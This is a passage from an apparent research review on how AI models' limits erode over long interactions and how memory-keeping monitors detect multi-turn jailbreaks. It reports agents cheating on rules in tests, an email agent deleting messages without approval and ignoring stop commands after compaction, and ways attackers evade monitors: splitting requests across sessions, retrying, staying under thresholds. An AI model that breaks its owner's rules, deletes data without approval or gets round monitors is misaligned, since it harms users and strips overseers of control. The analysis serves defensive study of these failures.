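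In these tests the cheating began before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in the context, so losing the rules does not explain why agents cheated. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the loss, because an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary.

Nobody would have noticed the loss from the agents' results either. Compacting earlier and more often made little difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, probably because the agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files. They could not recover the rules this way because no file contained them. A company that checks only whether the work gets done could therefore conclude that compaction is harmless.

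Summaries of real coding sessions show a similar bias in what they omit. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions between people and coding agents and identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge. It omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

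The overall loss is far smaller than the 83% of instructions that summaries dropped in tests by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open ones. Users in real sessions may also repeat the instructions they care about. The lower figure is probably the better guide to current coding agents, but even in that study, more than a third of the instructions about what not to touch were missing after one summary.

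A model can also become less likely to follow a rule that is still in its context. Chen describes a study by Gamage, also from 2026, in which compliance with prohibitions fell as a conversation grew longer, while compliance with rules that required an action held up. Gamage attributes this to the model paying less attention to the rule as other text accumulates. Chen's results don't contradict this, because the uncompressed history in which GLM-5.1 always obeyed was only 5,900 tokens long, which is short for an agent.

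### What records from deployed systems show

Public records probably overrepresent sudden failures, because an agent that wipes an inbox makes the news but people may never notice a limit that loosens over months.

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute mental health crises, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI said its safeguards worked effectively in short conversations.

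The statement deserves some weight because a company has little reason to invent such a flaw. But OpenAI did not publish failure rates for short and long conversations side by side, so the example could also reflect simple repetition. Even if the chance of failure stayed at 0.1% per reply, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 replies would be 63%.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put the new model's reliability above 95% in longer, more difficult conversations. Without a matching figure for short conversations, we can't tell how much of the gap between short and long ones remained.

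A later update from OpenAI describes short safety summaries that carry warning signs forward so the model can take them into account. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. If the extra context caused these gains, missing information, rather than weakened resistance, was probably part of the original problem. So a summary can preserve safety information as well as erase it, depending on what its writer is required to keep.

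In February 2023, after users published hostile and bizarre replies from the new Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model. It began relaxing the limit within days. The decision shows that Microsoft thought length was part of the problem, but most of the complaints were about the chatbot's tone. A cap also can't show whether a model's limits erode during a long conversation or the model just has more chances to fail, because shortening the conversation reduces both.

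The newsroom shop that gave away its stock in 2025 is another ambiguous case. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model's full context might have been the cause, but *Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, found no clear link between breakdowns and a full context. Journalists were also pressing the model hard, so the length of its history may have been incidental.

The best-known case of a lost instruction is from February 2026. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, had connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explained that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".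 The agent then began deleting emails. Wang and colleagues modeled their inbox experiment on this incident.

Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

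By Yue's account, the agent failed suddenly in the middle of a long task. It followed the instruction until compaction replaced it with a summary that left it out, and nobody had persuaded the agent to abandon it. Compaction doesn't explain everything, though. According to both incident records, the agent also ignored her commands to stop, which presumably came after the summary. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

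Some deletions result from programming errors that can happen at any point in a task, including an agent's first action. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things. It adds that an automatic safety measure had switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8 beforehand, which may have contributed.

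## How can a monitor add up weak warning signs over time?

A safeguard that checks each action alone can catch an agent that suddenly deletes a home directory, but not harm that builds up through acceptable-looking steps. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, put this blind spot formally. If a per-turn check gives turn i a risk score g(tᵢ) and blocks scores of τ or more, it misses every harmful conversation in which

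max g(tᵢ) < τ

meaning that even the riskiest turn stays under the limit. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary messages.

A monitor that averages the risk scores of individual turns can miss a long run of weak warning signs. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives the example of a conversation in which every turn scores 0.5. The average is still 0.5 after twenty turns, so an alarm set at 0.7 never sounds. Corll's formula instead starts from the riskiest turn's score and adds up to 0.45 in proportion to the share of turns that look suspicious, with further bonuses for signs such as steadily rising scores. It gives the example conversation a score of 0.95. But the share of suspicious turns doesn't grow with the conversation's length either, and harmless turns dilute it. If the suspicious turns score only 0.3 and earn no other bonus, eight out of every nine turns must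 look suspicious before the alarm sounds.

### Three ways to take the past into account

One remedy is to have a second model reread the whole transcript before each reply. It can connect messages that mean little separately, such as a final question about "them" and an earlier one that explains what "they" are. But the number of tokens it has to read grows quickly. If each turn adds 500 tokens, reading every message once takes 50,000 tokens over 100 turns, while rereading the whole transcript each turn takes about 2.5 million. Corll estimates that calling a model adds 100 to 500 milliseconds to each request, and warns that the transcript may contain instructions aimed at the second model.

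The conversation history that misled the first model may also mislead the second. In the Crescendo experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, probes classified harmful answers as mostly harmless when the full conversation came before them. No model can reread text that compaction has removed or that the user wrote in another conversation.

A running score uses far fewer resources. The monitor scores each new turn, adds the result to a stored total, and keeps only that total. But the total doesn't show what the evidence was. Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that this is a serious flaw when an attacker collects harmless-looking pieces in separate sessions, because the pieces are suspicious only in combination.

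One monitor keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components of known attacks, and for each session a model marks which of them the assistant's outputs supplied. Marked components stay on the user's checklist, while repeats and harmless sessions add nothing. The monitor raises an alarm when the checklist contains a set share of the components of a known attack. This method can't detect an attack that no expert has listed. Because nothing comes off the checklist, an ordinary user might also collect enough common components over several years to trigger an alarm.

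The third remedy compares the present state with a fixed starting point, as the mug shop's owner does by checking a receipt against the price list. Mishra and colleagues turn the user's stated purpose and a summary of the conversation at turn t into lists of numbers, e₀ and eₜ, and measure the distance

1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. Each turn requires a new summary and one comparison. Ten small steps in one direction count as much as one large step, just as they do when developers measure a model's weights from the original version.

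Harmless conversations also drift from their opening topic. Someone may start with a recipe and end by asking about trains, while an attacker may ask about chemistry throughout. Measuring how close a conversation is to a limit, such as a limit on the total discount given, is therefore more useful than measuring how far it has drifted from its topic.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that, under stated assumptions, a monitor that keeps re-estimating what is normal from recent behavior can miss slow change, because each small shift becomes part of the baseline for the next. In their simulations, a monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as agents learned new facts about a changing environment. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid both faults against every attacker.

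### The cumulative sum method

Factories faced a similar problem long before language models existed. A machine may go slightly out of adjustment without producing any single part that looks defective. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for detecting such shifts, now called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Its update is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

where sₜ is the new risk score, k is an allowance for normal variation, and G starts at zero. The alarm sounds when G reaches a threshold h.

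Suppose each of an attacker's messages scores 0.4 above the allowance. A per-turn alarm set at an excess of 1 never sounds. The cumulative excess reaches 2 on turn five, so an alarm set at a total of 2 sounds then.

In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains why the formula needs both the allowance and the zero. A plain sum of deviations from normal wanders further from zero over time, even when nothing has changed. Subtracting an allowance set above the normal average pulls the total down unless the scores have really risen. The zero stops the total from going negative, so a calm history can't hide a later attack. If a conversation opened with twenty turns that each fell 0.5 below the allowance, a total without the zero would stand at −10. The attacker could then take thirty steps of 0.4 before the alarm sounded, instead of five.

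Keeping the total from falling below zero doesn't stop an attacker from lowering it later with calm turns. After two turns that each add 0.4, one turn that scores 0.8 below the allowance brings the total back to zero. This is reasonable if the scores are uncertain evidence about what the user is doing, but not if they measure harm already done. Later harmless turns don't recover the money lost on discounted mugs, so a plain total is safer for harms such as money spent or files deleted.

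CUSUM with a high threshold also reacts more slowly to a single extreme event than a per-step check does. Bourazas notes that factories often run both, using the per-step check to catch sudden shifts and CUSUM to catch small, persistent ones.

### What is proved about its speed

The main proofs apply when the monitor replaces sₜ − k with the evidence each observation provides:

Zₜ = log(f₁(Xₜ) / f₀(Xₜ))

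Here Xₜ is the observation at turn t, f₀ gives its probability in normal use, and f₁ gives its probability during an attack. The log of f₁/f₀ is the same kind of log-odds evidence that may build up in a model's context, but the monitor uses it to decide whether an attack is under way. G is the total evidence since the starting turn that makes an attack look most likely, or zero if no starting turn gives a positive total.

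According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that a threshold of log γ gives an average of at least γ turns before a false alarm. The expected delay in detecting a real change, in the worst case, is then approximately

log γ / I

where I is the average evidence per turn after the change. No method with equally rare false alarms can do better as γ becomes very large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for any γ, not only for large ones, provided that the threshold gives exactly that average time to a false alarm.

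If each turn of an attack provides 0.6 units of evidence and the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 turns, detection takes about 15 turns. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about eight more turns. But the successful human attacks in the MHJ dataset averaged 5.4 prompts. To catch an attack within five turns at the original false-alarm rate, each turn would have to provide about 1.8 units, three times as much. Even the fastest possible monitor can be too slow for a short conversation, so CUSUM looks more promising for long agent tasks.

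The proofs also assume that observations are independent, that both f₀ and f₁ are known, and that the data change once and stay changed. Conversations fit these assumptions poorly:

- **Dependence:** neighboring turns usually share a topic, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring observations cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 observations to 38. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes an extension by Tze Leung Lai that covers dependent data, but the monitor must then know how each observation depends on the earlier ones.
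- **An unknown attack:** the attacker chooses f₁ and can change it. Lorden also found a version that searches over possible sizes of shift and is nearly optimal for one broad family of distributions. An attacker needn't stay within that family.
- **A moving target:** in gradual escalation, the scores may keep rising instead of jumping once to a new level.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to conversations and cites the 1986 proof. That proof requires known distributions, but *SafeDream*'s scores come from a trained classifier, so the proof doesn't show that its monitor is the fastest possible. CUSUM may still work well on these scores, but only tests can establish that.

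### Other kinds of guarantee

CUSUM controls the average time to a false alarm, so one will eventually occur if the monitor runs long enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a test that instead limits the chance of any false alarm during a run, whatever its length. The monitor divides the probability of the scores so far in a failed run by their probability in a successful run, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen limit. For example, a threshold of 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1% if the monitor knows both score distributions exactly. Unlike CUSUM's total, which cannot fall below zero, the ratio can keep shrinking during a long calm opening, which can delay a later alarm.

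Repeating an ordinary significance test does not give this protection. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a test at the 5% level, when repeated on a moving window after every observation, raised false alarms in 67% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 75% from another.

An attacker who knows the threshold can also try to stay just below it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) bounds the damage for a related test that counts unsafe outcomes over H tasks. Before the alarm, the number of unsafe outcomes beyond the accepted rate is at most about

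√(H × L / 2)

where L is the evidence needed for an alarm. If L is 8, the attacker can cause up to about 20 extra unsafe outcomes in 100 tasks, or 200 in 10,000. The total still grows, but the rate falls from one task in five to one in fifty. This works only if the monitor can tell which outcomes were unsafe, and for some actions even one is too many.

### Choosing the allowance

Yan and colleagues set the allowance k equal to the average score in benign conversations. Half of the normal variation is then above k, so the total G has no overall tendency to fall, and in a long benign conversation chance alone will eventually trigger an alarm. They expect G to stay near zero in such conversations, but their main test conversations averaged only about five turns, which left little time for it to climb.

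An approximation by David Siegmund, which Bourazas gives, shows how much the choice matters. It measures scores in standard deviations and k from the benign average:

average turns to a false alarm ≈ (eˣ − x − 1) / (2k²), where x = 2k(h + 1.166)

Replacing k with k minus the rise in scores gives the average time to detect an attack. The table uses a threshold of 5 and assumes independent, normally distributed scores.

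| Allowance above the benign average | Turns to a false alarm | Turns to detect a rise of 1 | Turns to detect a rise of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 938 | 10 | 60 |

With an allowance (k) of 0.5, a rise of 0.4 doesn't push the total up on average. The total crosses the threshold only by chance, after about 60 turns, and most conversations end before then. The standard rule is to set k halfway between the benign average and the average expected during an attack, so an operator has to decide how slow an attack the monitor should catch.

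Raising the threshold is a poor substitute for a larger allowance. With an allowance of zero, doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 extends the average time to a false alarm from 38 turns to about 125. Raising the allowance to 0.5 instead extends it to 938 turns, and making both changes extends it to about 141,000.

### Why most alarms will be false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor detects 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

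Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 11,000. The false alarm rate must also be measured per conversation, because a check that wrongly flags 1% of turns will flag about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations if its errors are independent.

Published test results can hide this problem because attacks are probably far more common in test sets than in real traffic. In Corll's test, attacks made up 5.5% of the data, and 81.5% of the flagged conversations were real attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 0.75% of the flagged conversations would be real attacks.

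A second, more careful check of the flagged conversations helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example, a second check that kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones would leave 81 real and about 100 false. It would dismiss far fewer false alarms if both checks reacted to the same harmless features. Many of Corll's false alarms came from role-play and creative writing, which could easily mislead a second check too.

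When so few alarms are real, an alarm can justify a mild response but not closing an account. Mishra and colleagues suggest options such as a warning, extra friction or a stricter policy for the rest of the session.

### Conversation, account or agent task

The narrowest choice is to add up evidence within a single conversation. This is the easiest to reconcile with privacy, since the software already needs the transcript to produce the next reply and can delete the score when the conversation ends. But an attacker can reset the score by opening a new chat.

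Isak and Dressman tested how much this helps attackers. They split two harmful goals into parts and gave the same parts to nine models in a single prompt, over several turns, or in separate sessions. Averaged over 1,080 runs, the models supplied at least half of what the goal required 18.7% of the time with a single prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% in separate sessions. Extra attempts may explain some of the increase, because each separate session could continue until its part was finished. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase. Still, a monitor that starts over with each conversation is least able to detect attacks split across separate sessions, which succeeded most often.

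Adding up warning signs across all of an account's conversations narrows this gap. In the same study, this raised the share of attacks detected from 44.6% to 75%. But the operator must then keep records that link conversations about a person's health, work and family, perhaps for months. People who share an account also share its score. An attacker can still spread the work over several accounts, so Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses. This would be more intrusive, and could combine the records of strangers who use the same network.

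Keeping less data reduces the harm to privacy. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which concerns psychological risks to users, recommends scoring the AI's responses rather than the users' messages, encrypting the results, and deleting them once they are no longer needed for monitoring. It also warns against using the results to judge individual users. That warning conflicts with account-level monitoring for misuse, which is meant to identify particular accounts. Deletion also trades some detection for privacy, because if scores expire after 30 days, an attacker who waits 31 days starts again from zero.

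Differential privacy is a partial solution. It adds random noise so that a published result reveals little about any one record, and *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) applies it to change detection. The technique seems better suited to noticing that a model's behavior has changed across many users than to investigating one account, because in an investigation the operator wants to learn about that account.

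For an agent, it makes sense to add up warning signs over the whole task, including any sessions and helper agents it involves. The monitor can store the owner's limits outside the agent's context, where compaction can't remove them, and check every action against them. In the OpenClaw incident, such a monitor could have blocked each deletion until it had a record of Yue's approval. Agents often handle emails and files from people who never agreed to monitoring, so a full log would copy those people's data. Counting deletions, payments and outgoing messages requires much less of their data.

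A monitor can total warning signs across several tasks or accounts. When customers of Anthropic's shop reused one another's discount codes, each purchase could look minor in that customer's record. The shop's total discounts would have shown the loss without identifying any customer.

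## How well do monitors with memory perform in tests?

In tests published in 2026, monitors that take earlier turns into account caught about nine in ten multi-turn attacks. They also wrongly flagged about 1% to 18% of harmless conversations. Both rates depend heavily on where the test conversations came from, and one detector that looked nearly perfect on artificial chats was unusable on real ones.

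The main results come from four monitors. SafeDream, from Yan and colleagues, reads the internal representations of the model it protects, adds up risk with the cumulative sum method, and predicts how the conversation might continue. Peak + Accumulation, from Corll, searches each message for suspicious phrases and needs no language model. Mishra and colleagues trained a small network, CRA-Net DA, on running measurements such as drift from the opening topic and decline in refusals. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger classifier that condenses each message into a list of numbers, compares these lists across the conversation, and looks back at individual words where needed. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

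| Monitor | Test conversations | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Check with little or no memory | Average timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | About 30,000 automated attacks, plus harmless chats written by GPT-4o | 88.7% | 7.9% | Caught 72.6%, flagged 22.4% | 1.11 turns before the model complied |
| Peak + Accumulation | 588 attacks, nearly all assembled by program, and 10,066 mostly real harmless chats | 90.8% | 1.2% | — | — |
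| CRA-Net DA | 240 synthetic conversations | 90%, fixed in advance | 17.5% | Caught 90%, flagged 70.8% | — |
| Hierarchical transformer | 5,856 attacks and 8,182 harmless chats, real and synthetic | 92.1% | 2.8% | Caught 36.2%, flagged 3.4% | — |

The simpler checks differ from row to row. For SafeDream, the check is WildGuard, a classifier that judges each turn alone. For CRA-Net DA, it is the largest drift from the opening topic at any one turn, and for the hierarchical transformer, it is a Llama model that sees only the last four messages. Corll compared the formula with a weighted average of the same scores rather than with a per-turn check.

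The table can't be used to rank the monitors because each was tested on different conversations. Corll also tested the Peak + Accumulation formula on SafeMTData, a collection of multi-turn attacks that use innocent-sounding language, and it caught none of them. SafeDream caught 89.7% of attacks from the same collection while flagging 8% of harmless chats. Corll excluded the SafeMTData result from the main results because the formula looks for phrases typical of attempts to override a model's instructions, and these attacks contain none. Gradual escalation often contains none either, so the 90.8% is weak evidence of how well the formula would detect it.

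### How early the alarm comes

Yan and colleagues count the turns between SafeDream's alarm and the first reply that at least two of three classifiers flag as harmful. The result depends heavily on that threshold. On average, SafeDream's alarm comes 1.53 turns too late if one classifier is enough, but 1.54 turns early if all three must flag the reply. SafeDream still raised its alarm about 1.6 turns before WildGuard under every definition, so the evidence that it reacts sooner than a per-turn check is stronger than the evidence that it reacts in time.

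SafeDream's early warning came more from predicting future turns than from adding up evidence. When Yan and colleagues removed the prediction, detection fell to 75.4% and the average warning shrank from 1.11 turns to 0.53. When they instead removed the cumulative sum, SafeDream caught more attacks (93.8%) and caught them earlier, but its false alarms rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Lowering the threshold on the full system might have had a similar effect, so this comparison doesn't show how much the cumulative sum helps at a fixed false alarm rate.

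The hierarchical transformer gives one classification for the whole conversation up to the user's last message. Hu and colleagues explain how it could score a conversation as it unfolds, but their main results are for complete conversations. They count each message as a turn, so the classifier's 24-turn limit covers about twelve exchanges, and it discards anything older. Half of their test conversations have eight messages or fewer, which is short for a system meant for long conversations.

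One comparison gives unusually clean evidence that relations between turns matter. The researchers kept the monitor's component that encodes each message but used a simple average in place of the component that compares messages. Detection fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and false alarms rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Averaging hides a few suspicious messages among many harmless ones.

### Artificial attacks and convenient harmless chats

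Corll built nearly all of the attacks from sentences in a collection of single prompts, sorted into categories that the formula is designed to detect, so the formula should do well on them. When Corll raised the weight given to repeated suspicious messages from 0.375 to 0.4, detection jumped from 77.4% to 89.8% because many of the assembled attacks had exactly the same score and crossed the alarm threshold together. Real attacks are unlikely to have such uniform scores.

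The tuning may also have used the test data. Corll reports that the final figures come from a fifth of the data, which was held back for testing. But the tuning chart shows the same 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations as the final results, and the same detection and false alarm rates at the chosen setting. The listed datasets also add up to exactly that number of conversations, so the final results appear to cover all the data rather than a fifth of it.

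Yan and colleagues made SafeDream's harmless chats by asking GPT-4o to write one on the topic of each attack. They then replaced any chat in which one of three classifiers flagged a turn. Matching the topics prevents a monitor from succeeding just by recognizing dangerous ones. But replacing flagged chats removes the harmless conversations most likely to cause false alarms, such as a novelist's questions about a poisoning.

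The comparison with WildGuard is also uneven because SafeDream had trained on other conversations from the same collections, while WildGuard used its default settings. AUROC at least removes the effect of the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. SafeDream scored 0.908, and the best of five per-turn classifiers scored 0.818. SafeDream therefore did better on this data, but by less than the false alarm rates in the table suggest.

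Mishra and colleagues document several of these problems in their own work. In one public dataset, every gradual attack had three turns and every other conversation had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly. So they built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight turns. On the first version, CRA-Net (an earlier form of their monitor) had an AUROC of 0.993. This fell to 0.829 after GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates behind the conversations, so part of the first score came from memorized wording. CRA-Net DA, which they trained to ignore differences between types of attack, scored 0.919 on both versions.

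CRA-Net DA did worse on new kinds of attack. Mishra and colleagues trained it on four types of attack and tested it on a fifth, rotating through all five, and the average AUROC was only 0.647. For attacks that split a forbidden request into fragments, the AUROC was 0.259, meaning the monitor usually rated the attacks as safer than the harmless conversations.

CRA-Net DA's false alarms also depended heavily on its threshold. With a threshold set on the expanded benchmark, it flagged all 1,000 conversations in a sample that ChatGPT users had shared online. Mishra and colleagues then raised the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492, and the false alarms disappeared. But they chose the new threshold on the same 1,000 conversations, so the absence of false alarms is partly a result of that choice. They also report that detection rose from 90% to 100%. Raising the threshold can't increase detection if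 the model and the attacks stay the same, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to different data.

CRA-Net made the opposite error on attacks written by people. In a test with 750 such attacks of three turns each, it ranked attacks above harmless chats fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.919. But at the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, while flagging 1.8% of harmless chats. A monitor can therefore rank attacks above harmless chats on new data and still miss most attacks until someone resets its threshold.

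Hu and colleagues used the broadest test set, which included harmless chats from five collections and other harmless chats written to resemble attacks. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest competitor to their transformer classifier, caught 78.3% of attacks and flagged 5.8% of harmless chats. Some of the transformer's lead may come from overlap between its training and test data. Hu and colleagues trained it on almost 99,000 conversations, many from the same collections used in the test. They removed test conversations whose beginnings or endings matched the training data, but the two sets still share sources and styles of attack.

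### Why a signal from single prompts changes in dialogue

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* took an existing detector for single prompts, GradSafe, and tested whether it works in conversations. GradSafe adds an agreeable opening such as "Sure" to a prompt and computes the gradient, which shows how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. The detector stores their average direction, g, and scores a new prompt x by

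S(x) = cos(∇L(x), g)

where ∇L(x) is the gradient for the new prompt, restricted to the weights where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. A score near 1 means that the prompt closely resembles known harmful ones.

To apply this to a conversation, the researchers scored overlapping groups of user messages and kept the highest score. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the 537 human attacks in the MHJ dataset. With groups of three messages, the AUROC was 0.98 against 183 harmless AI-written conversations, but 0.76 against 2,000 real chats from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the AI-written conversations flagged 90.9% of the WildChat ones.

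The synthetic chats were polished, mostly two turns long, and about topics like cooking and travel. Real chats are messier and include role-play, emotional outbursts and questions about sensitive subjects, which can produce gradients similar to those of harmful prompts. A manual check also found jailbreak templates among the supposedly harmless WildChat conversations, so some of the false alarms may have been justified.

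The detector caught fewer attacks when it scored more messages together. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real chats, it caught 50.8% of attacks when it scored each message alone, 40% when it scored messages in groups of three, and 32% when it scored all the user's messages together. The most likely explanation is that harmless messages dilute the signal from harmful ones. In a simplified example, a harmful message has a gradient of length 1 that points exactly along g, so its score is 1. Three harmless messages each add a gradient of length 1 at right angles to g and to one another. The combined gradient has length √4 = 2, but its component along g is still 1, so the score falls to 0.5. With eight harmless messages, it would fall to 1/3.

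Dilution doesn't explain all the results, because the pattern reversed on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Scoring all the messages together worked best on that model, but its AUROC was only 0.59, compared with 0.56 for single messages. On Llama, neither subtracting the effect of the earlier context nor building the reference direction from multi-turn attacks improved the results.

Automated Crescendo attacks were even harder to detect. On 149 attacks that had succeeded against Llama, scoring single messages was no better than guessing. Scoring groups of three was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.31, because the detector rated the attackers' messages as more harmless than ordinary users' messages. The attackers asked formal, polite questions, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector didn't read. This fits the earlier finding that a probe rates harmful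 answers as mostly harmless when they follow a Crescendo conversation. Any monitor that ignores the model's replies is likely to have the same weakness.

### Running scores against whole transcripts

Of these studies, only Mishra and colleagues' compares running scores with language models that read the whole transcript, using the same conversations. The language models did better on synthetic data. GPT-4o-mini separated attacks from harmless conversations perfectly on both versions of the benchmark, while CRA-Net DA flagged 17.5% of the harmless conversations when it caught 90% of attacks. A hand-weighted sum of the running measurements flagged 72.5% of them, slightly more than the simple check in the table.

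The results were more mixed on the human-written attacks. Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.997, ahead of CRA-Net DA's 0.929. Llama Guard 3, which had also been nearly perfect on synthetic conversations, scored only 0.695. Evidently, a monitor can read the whole conversation and still fail to recognize the attack. Qwen3Guard's exact lead is uncertain because its result comes with another impossible figure, a 100% false alarm rate at 90% detection, which an AUROC that high rules out.

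Mishra and colleagues argue that running scores need less computation than transcript readers and can raise an alarm during the conversation. Their network takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing the measurements it needs took 73 milliseconds per turn, compared with 84 for Llama Guard to read the entire transcript. At 128 turns, the measurements took 1.7 seconds per turn, because the software recalculated them from the beginning each time. Storing earlier results should make a running score much faster. A transcript reader could also raise an alarm early if the operator ran it after every turn, but this would take more computation in total.

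Cumulative Query Auditing is a simpler whole-conversation check. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the salami-slicing attack, join all of a user's messages into one text and use a model to check whether it is harmful. If that model flags the text, the protected model refuses to answer the latest message. The check leaves out the protected model's replies, so it may miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

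It blocked at least 44.8% of salami attacks and at most 64.8% of other multi-turn attacks. These are probably percentages of the attacks that worked without the defense, since Zhang and colleagues report other defenses that way. If so, an attack that succeeded 87% of the time, as the five-turn salami script did in one of their tests on GPT-4o, would still succeed up to about 48% of the time.

A filter that screened each incoming message separately lowered that 87% only to 84%, so even this crude memory helped considerably against an attack made of small steps. To judge the defense, an operator would also need to know how many harmless conversations it refuses, especially long ones about sensitive subjects, because a check that refused every conversation would block all attacks.

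### What AI companies use

In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters aimed mainly at requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The new version evaluates each reply in the context of the whole conversation. Attackers had exploited the previous version, which examined outputs in isolation. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more, which limits the compute needed to read long transcripts.

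Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic, far below the false alarm rates in the academic tests. But this figure covers a narrow range of subjects and doesn't measure how many gradual attacks succeed.

OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs forward, are another kind of memory. OpenAI evaluated them by how safe the model's replies were, so the results can't be compared with the detection rates in the table. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 also lists account-level enforcement among its safeguards against biological misuse. But a company can ban an account after one clear violation, so this doesn't mean OpenAI adds up weak signs across a user's conversations.

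### Attackers who respond to the monitor

The attacks in these tests were mostly designed to get past the model, not the monitor. The attacks in SafeDream's main test had been adapted to a model's replies, but not to SafeDream's alarms. Mishra and colleagues planned tests with three automatic edits that make attacks harder to spot, but edits chosen in advance are a much weaker challenge than an attacker who learns from each failure. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* makes no claim about attackers who target its detector, and Crescendo evaded that detector even though it wasn't designed to.

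An attacker can get past a monitor by trying repeatedly, even without adapting. If a monitor catches 90% of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 goes undetected is about 88%. The attacker can then reuse whatever approach worked, so a detection rate measured on fixed conversations probably overstates the protection.

Retrying can expose an attacker if the operator keeps records. At the same 90% detection rate, an attacker would set off nine alarms on average before the first undetected attempt. An account-level monitor could link these alarms as a pattern, while a monitor that checks each conversation separately would produce nine unconnected alarms, any of which could be false.

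A realistic test would run the monitor and the model together and give attackers a fixed number of attempts. The attackers would see only what a real user sees, such as a refusal or a warning, and could change their approach after each attempt. The testers would count the harmful answers that reached the attacker before any alarm. They would also run the same system, with the same threshold, on a large sample of real conversations not used to tune it.

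## Can a model be made to keep its limits through a long interaction?

A monitor can raise an alarm when a model starts to comply with harmful requests, but developers have also tried to stop it from doing so. As the log-odds example showed, a defense that only lowers the starting probability of a harmful reply delays the point at which one becomes likely, while a defense that reduces how much each turn adds to the log-odds slows the rise. A defense that limits the total increase might hold through a very long conversation.

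### Capping movement away from the assistant

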